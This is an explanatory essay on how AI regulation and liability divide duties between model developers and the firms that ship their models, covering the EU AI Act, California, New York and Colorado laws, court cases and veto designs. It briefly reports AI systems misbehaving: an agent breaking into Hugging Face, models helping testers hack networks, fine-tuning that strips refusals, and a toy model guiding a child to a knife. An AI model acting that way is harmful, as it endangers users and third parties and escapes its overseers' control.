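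The annex does not list test results. The Act requires more of providers whose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also keep a detailed record of the evaluations and results for the EU's AI Office, but not for customers. The company that makes the coding assistant is therefore entitled to know how much text Claude can take in at once, but not how often Claude helped testers break into a network. Anthropic might have to disclose something about this as one of the model's limitations, though the Act largely lets Anthropic decide how much detail to give.

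A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence does not owe even this documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

### Rebranding or repurposing a system

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build by putting its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The drafters' stated reason was legal certainty. The regulator still needs to know which company is responsible when a product changes hands or purpose.

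Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general office chatbot and sets it up to score job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency, not the chatbot's maker, will be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The maker will still have to give the agency the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in a usage policy might be enough, so the maker has a legal reason to forbid such uses even if it never checks whether customers obey.

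If the agency only rebrands an existing hiring system, a contract can leave the provider's duties with the original maker. The Act does not allow this for a company that modifies a system or changes its purpose.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies fine-tune a model before they ship it, and the Act does not specify how much change makes a company the provider of a new model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published in July. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

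Take a company that fine-tunes a model trained with 3×10^25 operations and uses 10^22 operations to do it:

10^22 ÷ (3×10^25) ≈ 0.00033, or about 0.03%

The threshold for this model is 10^25 operations, a thousand times what the company used. The developer therefore remains responsible for the original model, and the company has only the duties that come with its own product.

A fine-tuning job of 10^22 operations is already large. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^22 operations would cover about 17 billion tokens, which is far more text than most companies have. The company would need about 17 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

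A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a substitute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the substitute is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The company in the example would be below both.

If a company crosses the threshold, its duties as a provider cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the original developer keeps its own duties. The threshold applies only to firms other than the original developer. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, however much computing the fine-tuning used.

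The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and should not be "unduly burdened" if they make only a small modification. That is a good reason to spare a firm that trains a model to follow its house style.

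The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, though. Training away a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train a leading model. The European Commission could argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the threshold. A company that removed a model's safeguards and sold the modified model could reasonably cite that answer in its defence.

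A company can also inherit a model provider's duties without changing the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps those duties unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If a developer in another country excludes the EU and a start-up in Berlin builds the model into an app anyway, the start-up becomes responsible for the model and would have to give the Commission documentation about training it never saw.

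### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and binds "frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full text, defines these as developers who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

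A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

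California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details. The law does not set a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model, so a developer that published an alarming report and released the model the same day would break the law only if its own framework prohibited the release.

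A company that has only shipped other firms' models is not a frontier developer, however many users it has. The legislature wrote that it wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In an analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill a "light-touch approach" aimed at the largest developers. The exemption makes sense for a start-up, but it also covers a very large company that builds a risky product on someone else's model.

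The requirements are less clear for a company that has trained its own frontier model and also ships another firm's, as Microsoft may do. The duty to publish a report applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", and the text does not specify whose model. Read literally, Microsoft might owe a report on Claude. A better reading is probably that each developer reports on its own models, because the report has to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, which covers its own models.

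Companies that fine-tune a frontier model probably fall outside SB 53 too, because the definition depends on how much computing "the person has used". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that someone fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

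SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the law does not specify who must have modified it, and that the original developer may not know about another firm's changes. This worry seems somewhat overstated, since the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and developers do not normally deploy versions of their models that outsiders have modified. But if the original developer is not responsible for a version modified by an outsider, there is probably no one who is responsible for it.

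These definitions may soon change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend any updates, including to the definition of a frontier developer, by 1 January 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the one rule that could have directly stopped a release.

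The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. The developer must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company that earns billions.

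One New York clause penalises "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model without the required statement. Despite that broad wording, a firm that only hosts or ships another firm's model, such as a cloud host, is probably safe, because only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

### Colorado

Colorado regulates decisions about people, not frontier models. The state repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect, and the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. These include decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance.

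Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company can be a "developer" without training a model, because the definition includes anyone who sells or licenses a covered tool. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Claude is therefore a developer, and the employer that uses the tool is the deployer. Anthropic is also a developer if it designed or marketed Claude as a component for such tools, but not if the firm built Claude into one without Anthropic's actual knowledge. A model company that doesn't ask what its customers are building may therefore have fewer obligations than one that does.

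A general chatbot can fall outside the law if nobody markets it for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits using its output for such decisions. Anthropic's standard policy may not meet the second condition, because it allows these uses if a qualified person reviews them. To be safe, a chatbot company could ban these uses in its own terms.

Nobody has to test the tool before launch. The developer must tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, kinds of training data, known limitations and significant updates, and explain how to monitor it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a human to reconsider where that is commercially reasonable. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports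 that the 2024 law would have required both firms to take care to avoid discrimination, and that Colorado scaled it back after the federal government and the state's own governor criticized it as too broad. The new law limits how far the two firms can shift the cost of discrimination claims by contract.

It is unclear when enforcement will start, because xAI has sued over the law. LawFuel reported in June that a court had paused enforcement until after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

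| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty before release | Is a firm that ships another's model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Document the model; test it if it has systemic risk | Only if it modifies the model heavily or the developer has excluded the EU |
| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Check the system against the Act's requirements | Yes, as the system's provider |
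| California | In force | Publish a report by the day of release | Probably not |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a report; file a disclosure statement | Probably not |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold as of June | No testing; documents for customers | Yes, if it sells a tool for consequential decisions |

### How OpenAI reads its duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the California and EU rules. The framework, which is separate from Microsoft's document of the same name, shows how a developer that supplies many other companies divides responsibility when it writes the document itself.

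OpenAI makes one of its American companies responsible for complying with California's law and names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first reduces them. The framework covers models that OpenAI has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", but does not mention Microsoft or any duty of a company that ships OpenAI's models.

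For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples include a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident, and "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. Connecting a model to a new OpenAI agent could therefore lead to a new report. The examples do not include Microsoft connecting the same model to every customer's email. OpenAI could still act on such a change, since these are only examples, but it would have to find out about it.

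OpenAI also reviews the report every six months, but will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Developers now release models so often that this exception could apply much of the time. Other firms' products may keep using an older model long after OpenAI releases its successor.

OpenAI's plan for limiting manipulation, such as the use of a model to influence an election, depends heavily on other firms. OpenAI considers this risk best handled by safeguards like monitoring after release, not by tests beforehand. But it cannot see customers' prompts when its models run on Microsoft's Foundry, so Microsoft has to do that monitoring. OpenAI may have arranged this by contract, but its framework does not disclose that the safeguard depends partly on another company.

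### What falls between the firms

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model, but a model can do harm before then. According to the EU Act's preamble, a model is not considered on the market if its developer uses it only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and keeps the summaries confidential. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models.

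Sharing a model with one partner is harder to classify. Under California law, a developer deploys a model by letting another company use it or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is for that company to help develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos to approved partners most likely counts as deployment.

OpenAI could have given that reason for sharing its early GPT-4 with Microsoft in 2022, although the law would probably not have covered GPT-4 anyway, because the model took too little computing power to train. If a developer shared a larger model for the same reason today, and its partner connected the model to live users without telling the developer, the developer might have no duty to publish anything. The partner would have none either, unless it also counted as a frontier developer. The EU Act is stricter. It exempts testing before release but not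 testing in real-world conditions, so a company would struggle to describe a trial on unsuspecting search users in Germany as exempt research.

A deployer in California can read a public summary of the developer's tests, which is more than the EU's minimum list guarantees, but the developer can wait until release to publish it. If Microsoft had relied only on the public summary for Fable 5.2, it would have had two days to work out what the results meant for a product that reads people's email.

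Information about harm has to travel back from the product to the developer, but the laws do little to ensure that it does. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when it discovers the incident. Suppose the coding assistant gets Claude through Amazon, and an attack that Claude carries out almost unaided causes $2 billion in damage. Amazon may be able to tell from its logs what happened, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts, and its 15 days do not start until it finds out. SB 53 does not require Amazon to report an incident involving another company's model. Amazon could use the reporting channel that California must provide for the public, but it might hesitate to report both its customer and its supplier.

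New York could narrow this gap without a new law, because its office can adopt further reporting rules. For example, the office could require large developers to show how they would learn of an incident on another firm's cloud. Anthropic would then have a legal reason to insist that Amazon tell it about serious misuse, and Amazon would have to decide how much customer privacy to give up to sell the model.

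## Who is liable when the shipped model causes harm?

When a regulator fines an AI firm, the money normally goes to the state, so a person injured by an AI product usually has to sue to get compensation. If one firm built the model and another shipped it, much of the lawsuit may be about which of them is responsible.

Suppose a child asks a talking bear like Kumma where to find a knife, the bear answers, and the child is badly cut. The toymaker put a general-purpose model into a toy, and the developer trained the model that produced the answer. The parents can sue both firms, but they would have to prove different things about each.

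### What the family has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the family would have to show that a firm owed the child a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. This is easier to show against the toymaker, which knew that small children would use the bear and could have tested it with the questions they ask.

*Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) points out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. The toymaker might offer that as an excuse, but a court could equally conclude that a careful company would have paid for independent tests before selling the bear.

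A warning on the box that AI makes mistakes may not protect the toymaker either. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Google ships those summaries in its own search engine, so the ruling does not settle what a developer owes when another firm ships its model.

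Negligence is harder to prove against the developer. In Florida, a firm whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care only if it could control the risk. A developer that runs its own API can block a toymaker within hours. But Anthropic cannot see the prompts that reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, so it could argue that it had no chance to notice a dangerous toy using Claude that way. The family could still claim that Anthropic trained the model carelessly.

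In a product liability claim, the family has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but in principle does not have to prove carelessness. In practice, many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which raises many of the same questions about care. The family also has to convince the court that the bear's software is a product. The bear's words led the child to the knife, and American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products.

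The maker of a component can be liable too. Under Florida law, it is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker "substantially participates" in building the component into the product and that integration makes the product defective. The second test is demanding. In 2006 a federal court in Florida held that a company had not met it merely by designing car seats with the carmaker.

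A model that tells an adult where people keep knives is not obviously defective. The mistake was to put it in a toy bear for small children, so the family would probably have to show that the developer took part in that decision. Most deployers sign up online and build their products without the developer's help. The family would have a better case if the developer's engineers had helped design the bear. Developers therefore have a legal reason to avoid working closely with inexperienced customers, who need the most help.

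The family could also accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the toymaker. They would have to show that the developer actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Routine services do not count. OpenAI learned what Kumma was telling children when the consumer group PIRG reported it. If OpenAI had kept supplying the toymaker for months afterwards, the claim would have been much stronger.

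| Claim | What to prove about the toymaker | What to prove about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took too little care in designing, testing or selling the bear | It could foresee and control the risk but took too little care |
| Defective product | The bear's design was unsafe for children, or its warnings were inadequate | Usually not available, because the developer did not make the bear |
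| Defective component | Not needed | The model was defective, or the developer helped to build it into an unsafe bear |
| Aiding and abetting | Not needed | It knew of the toymaker's wrongdoing and gave substantial help |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought several of these claims after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app, and had exchanged messages with one of them moments before he died. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

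Google had not shipped the app, so Garcia's case against it depended on where the technology came from. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched their chatbot about a year later.

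Google supplied the start-up with cloud computing from 2023. In August 2024, it agreed to license the start-up's model and rehire both founders in a $2.7 billion deal. If these allegations are accurate, Google used its deployment authority to keep a chatbot from the public, and the engineers it turned down then released a similar one through another company.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the claims against Google. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling established no facts against Google.

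Conway held that Google would not be a component maker just because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Together, these allegations were enough for the component claim to proceed.

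They also supported the aiding and abetting claim. Google's employees had researched the dangers of its language models, which made it plausible that Google knew the app was defective. Conway distinguished the case from one that the Supreme Court decided in 2023, in which Twitter had offered the terrorist group ISIS the same service as everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

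Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or its characters' human mannerisms, but not where she objected to the ideas the characters expressed. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold that at such an early stage.

Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology "flummoxed" the judge. The judge's reasoning about cloud services does seem too broad. If renting out the chips that run a chatbot counts as taking part in its design, Amazon and Microsoft would have to worry about liability for thousands of customers' products. Later courts may well limit the ruling to relationships as close as the one Garcia described.

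Google denied even that relationship. It told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury decided whether that was true. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

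The ruling is still useful to other families because it shows one way to plead a case against a technology supplier. But it came from a single trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, partly because of "potential litigation related liabilities", according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August it was still losing $8–9 million a month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property.

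The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which scheduled a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. A buyer on those terms would get the technology without taking on the lawsuits. People with unpaid claims would normally have to share with the company's other creditors whatever it has left.

Before it went bankrupt, Character Technologies also cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. If one of those models harmed a user, the user's family might have to bring its component claim against a developer that had never dealt with Character Technologies.

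### The EU's new product rules

A family in Europe will soon have a clearer route to a product liability claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that did not make clear whether software was a product. The new rules count software, including AI that runs on someone else's servers, as a product. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

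Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). So a toy bear sold last Christmas would normally fall under the old rules, but that could change if the toymaker replaces its AI model with a very different one.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, according to a European Parliament summary. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. A model that the shipping firm accesses through an API would most likely count as a component, because the directive includes digital services that a product needs to work.

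A retailer that sells the bear under its own brand is also liable, because a firm that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance. If the real maker is outside the EU, as FoloToy is, the family can sue the importer.

When several firms are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The firms cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe the victim. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, a manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a very small firm that supplied a software component. This could protect a start-up that sells the toymaker a speech filter, but not a company the size of OpenAI.

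A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the cause was within its control, for example a software update or a failure to provide one. A developer that serves its model through an API can change the model at any time, so it may remain liable for much longer than a developer that has published the weights.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a toymaker builds such a model into a toy bear, the family can sue the toymaker, but not the developer, over the model's defects. It is less clear whether a company like Alibaba could use this exemption, because it presumably gives models away partly to attract paying customers.

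A firm that substantially modifies another firm's product, outside the original maker's control, is liable for it as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial, roughly, if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original maker had not foreseen. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may meet this test even if it costs very little and falls far below the one-third computing threshold used for the AI Act. A system's continued learning after release can also count as a substantial modification.

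Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as personal injury and damage to data they do not use professionally. If someone uses the coding assistant to hack into a bank, the bank would need another legal basis for suing the firms behind the assistant.

### Who pays a $10 million judgment?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a court awards the injured child $10 million and finds the toymaker 60% responsible and the developer 40%. Their contract caps what the developer can owe the toymaker at one year of the fees the toymaker pays, which came to $500,000 last year. The toymaker has also promised to indemnify the developer against claims that result from breaches of the usage policy.

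The two clauses only affect how the firms divide the cost. They don't change what the child can collect, because the child never agreed to the contract.

Under joint and several liability, the child can collect the whole $10 million from the developer. If no indemnity applies, the developer can then claim the toymaker's share, which lawyers call contribution:

$10 million × 60% = $6 million

The developer is left paying $4 million. The cap makes no difference, because it limits only what the developer owes the toymaker.

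If the child collects from the toymaker instead, the toymaker would normally claim $4 million back from the developer. Assuming the cap covers such claims, the toymaker recovers only $500,000 and pays the remaining $9.5 million. The family's choice of whom to collect from can therefore shift $3.5 million from one firm to the other.

The indemnity matters more than the cap. If the toymaker broke the usage policy, it must repay the developer in full, and so bears the entire $10 million. This assumes the indemnity covers harm that was partly the developer's fault. Courts often read such promises narrowly, so a real developer might recover less.

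Now suppose the toymaker is insolvent and has only $1 million left for this claim. The child still receives the full $10 million, but the developer can recover at most $1 million through the indemnity and has to bear the other $9 million.

This would not be true in every American state, because many have limited or abolished joint and several liability. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays only its own share. The child there would get $4 million from the developer and $1 million from the toymaker, and lose the remaining $5 million. If the court found the developer not liable, the child would get only the toymaker's $1 million.

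| Situation | Child receives | Toymaker bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability; child collects from the developer | $10m | $6m | $4m |
| Joint liability; child collects from the toymaker; cap applies | $10m | $9.5m | $0.5m |
| Joint liability; indemnity applies | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Joint liability; indemnity applies; toymaker insolvent | $10m | $1m | $9m |
| Separate shares; no indemnity; toymaker insolvent | $5m | $1m | $4m |
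| Developer not liable; toymaker insolvent | $1m | $1m | $0 |

### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts. The idea attracted more support in 2026 as AI agents began to cause harm without being told to.

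In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants American courts to apply to advanced AI an existing rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. He argues that no precaution can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. His main example is an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

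The best argument for strict liability is that a negligence rule can leave victims with nothing when the company was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Strict liability would also spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a secretive company. An article from The Conversation, republished by Factkeepers as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), argues that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

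American courts usually reserve the ultrahazardous category for activities that are not in common use, and chatbots are widely used. Porcaro could reply that running an autonomous agent that can hack is very different from asking a chatbot for a recipe. But in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was running its own agent, and it is less obvious that a developer should pay for all the harm when a separate deployer chose the setting and the safeguards.

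Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, might push developers into their customers' markets, and might not make developers more careful. A large enough cyberattack could cost more than the developer is worth, and the threat of a larger judgment doesn't make a company more careful if it already expects to go bankrupt.

The developer of an open model earns little from it directly and cannot monitor or withdraw the published weights, yet it might have to pay for harm caused by any stranger who downloads them. Many developers would probably stop publishing, which would be a serious loss for companies that need a cheap model they can run privately. This objection to developer liability is weaker for a model that can carry out major cyberattacks, since there is already a good case against publishing one.

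Liability might also lead developers to compete with their customers. If Anthropic had to pay whenever a hiring tool built on Claude caused harm, it would want to control how that tool worked. The simplest way would be to sell its own hiring tool and stop supplying other firms. Anthropic's tool might be safer, because the firm that knows the model best would design it, but employers would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

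A bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as in committee.

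The proposed AI LEAD Act would let victims sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that other deployers could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

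Senator Josh Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, and that the same should be true of AI (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would help the family with the talking bear mainly by letting them sue a developer that can afford to pay, instead of a small toymaker abroad.

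But the toymaker decided to give this model to small children. If the toymaker can usually get out of the case, it has less reason to test the bear. The developer would probably reply that the toymaker had misused the model, and the court would have to decide whether the misuse was intentional. Barnes & Thornburg separately object that the bill is unfair because it would also cover harm that occurred before it became law.

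The bill would also bar enforcement of contract terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability for harm. In the $10 million example, a cap that cuts the developer's share from $4 million to $500,000 might be unenforceable. Without the cap, the toymaker would bear $6 million instead of $9.5 million.

### Control, shared liability and insurance

Another option is to divide the cost according to how much control each firm had over the risk. A developer that served the bear's model through its own API would pay more than one that had handed over the weights. This rule would give the firm best able to prevent the harm the strongest reason to do so.

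The main objection is that a firm could reduce its share of liability by giving up control. Anthropic insisted on human review of Fable traffic on Amazon's cloud, and under this rule that decision could count against it in court, while a developer that chose not to review traffic might pay less. Courts could discourage firms from giving up control by considering how much they could reasonably have kept, though the two sides would then argue about what was reasonable.

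Joint liability with contribution, the EU's approach, spares the victim that argument. The child gets paid first, and the firms, which have the logs and the contract, work out their shares afterwards. The drawback is that the richest firm has to cover whatever insolvent firms can't pay. In the example, a developer that was 40% responsible bore 90% of the cost. Developers might respond by refusing to supply start-ups. This is a real disadvantage, but the developer at least chose its customer and earned fees from it, while the child had no say in either firm's decisions.

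Compulsory insurance could reduce that cost. If every toymaker that used AI had to carry $10 million of cover, the insurer would pay the child even if the toymaker went bankrupt, and the developer would not have to pay the toymaker's share. Insurers could also keep an untested bear off the market by refusing to cover it.

Insurers would find this risk hard to price, though. They normally set premiums from past claims, and there have been few so far. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could cause harm in thousands of products on the same day, and an insurer that covered many of them might be unable to pay. Premiums high enough to cover this could drive small deployers out of business. It might make sense to begin with products such as children's toys, where the injuries are serious but a single flaw is less likely to bankrupt the insurer.

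## How would a veto over release work?

A veto right would let someone stop a release before the product hurts anyone, whereas liability makes a firm pay afterwards. The veto needs a trigger, agreed evidence, a deadline, a route of appeal and a technical means of enforcing a refusal. The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft bypassed in India apparently had no technical means of enforcement.

### Five designs

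The developer and deployer can sign a contract that gives a veto to either firm or to a joint board. An outside evaluator's veto can come from a contract or a law, while a government's veto requires a law. In the table, the terms of the first four vetoes are illustrations, and the last row follows a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| Veto | Trigger | Evidence | Deadline | Appeal | What makes a refusal effective |
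|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, in the licence | A product for a new group of users, or new powers for the model | Deployer's tests of the finished product | 10 working days | Independent expert | Developer withholds access for live users |
| Deployer's, over an update | Developer announces a new version | Deployer's tests of both versions | 30 days | Independent expert, if the developer calls the old version unsafe | Developer keeps the old version running |
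| Joint board | First use by anyone outside the two firms | Both firms' tests | 15 working days | Chief executives, then an independent expert | Release software needs a code from each firm |
| Outside evaluator's | A model more capable than the last | Evaluator's own tests and the developer's records | Agreed before testing starts | Second evaluator, chosen at random | Contract or law makes approval a condition of release |
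| Government's | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department's case to a judge | 72 hours for evaluators to report a risk | Presumably a higher court | Court order |

A developer's veto could have stopped FoloToy's talking bear before it went on sale. If OpenAI's terms had required consent for any product aimed at small children, FoloToy would have had to send OpenAI its test results before release. OpenAI could have limited FoloToy to a few hundred test requests a day until it was satisfied with the results. The consent requirement has to be narrow, because a developer can't review every new feature of every customer's app. In 2022, OpenAI gave up on approving apps one by one.

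The contract also has to specify what happens if the developer doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, the developer can block a product by ignoring an email, but if it counts as consent, a busy developer approves products it has never looked at. Consent seems the better default for most products, and refusal for the few that could help someone kill many people.

A deployer can always decline to offer a new model. Refusing a change to a model already in its product is harder, because a developer that runs the model can replace it overnight. A bank that has spent a month checking its loan assistant would want the old version to stay available while it tests the new one. The developer would have to pay to run both, and it would need an exception for dangerous flaws so that the deployer couldn't use its veto to keep shipping them. If the deployer runs the model itself, the developer needs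 the right to make the deployer install a fix.

What triggers the joint board's review matters more than how the board votes. A trigger of "first use by anyone outside the two firms" would plainly have covered the India test. Requiring a code from each firm in the release software would at least prevent anyone from skipping the board by accident.

An evaluator's veto depends heavily on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warns that companies may choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators would publish their findings but have no veto, and an agency would decide whether to act.

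### Anthropic's three versions of a government veto

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have proposed three times since June 2026 that the government have the power to block models, with different tests each time. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to go through technical testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates his call for mandatory third-party tests to 10 June.

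Two days later, the government stopped Fable 5 by another route. Fortune reported that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington had shown it could stop a model, but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough.

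Anthropic's June framework offers one answer. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
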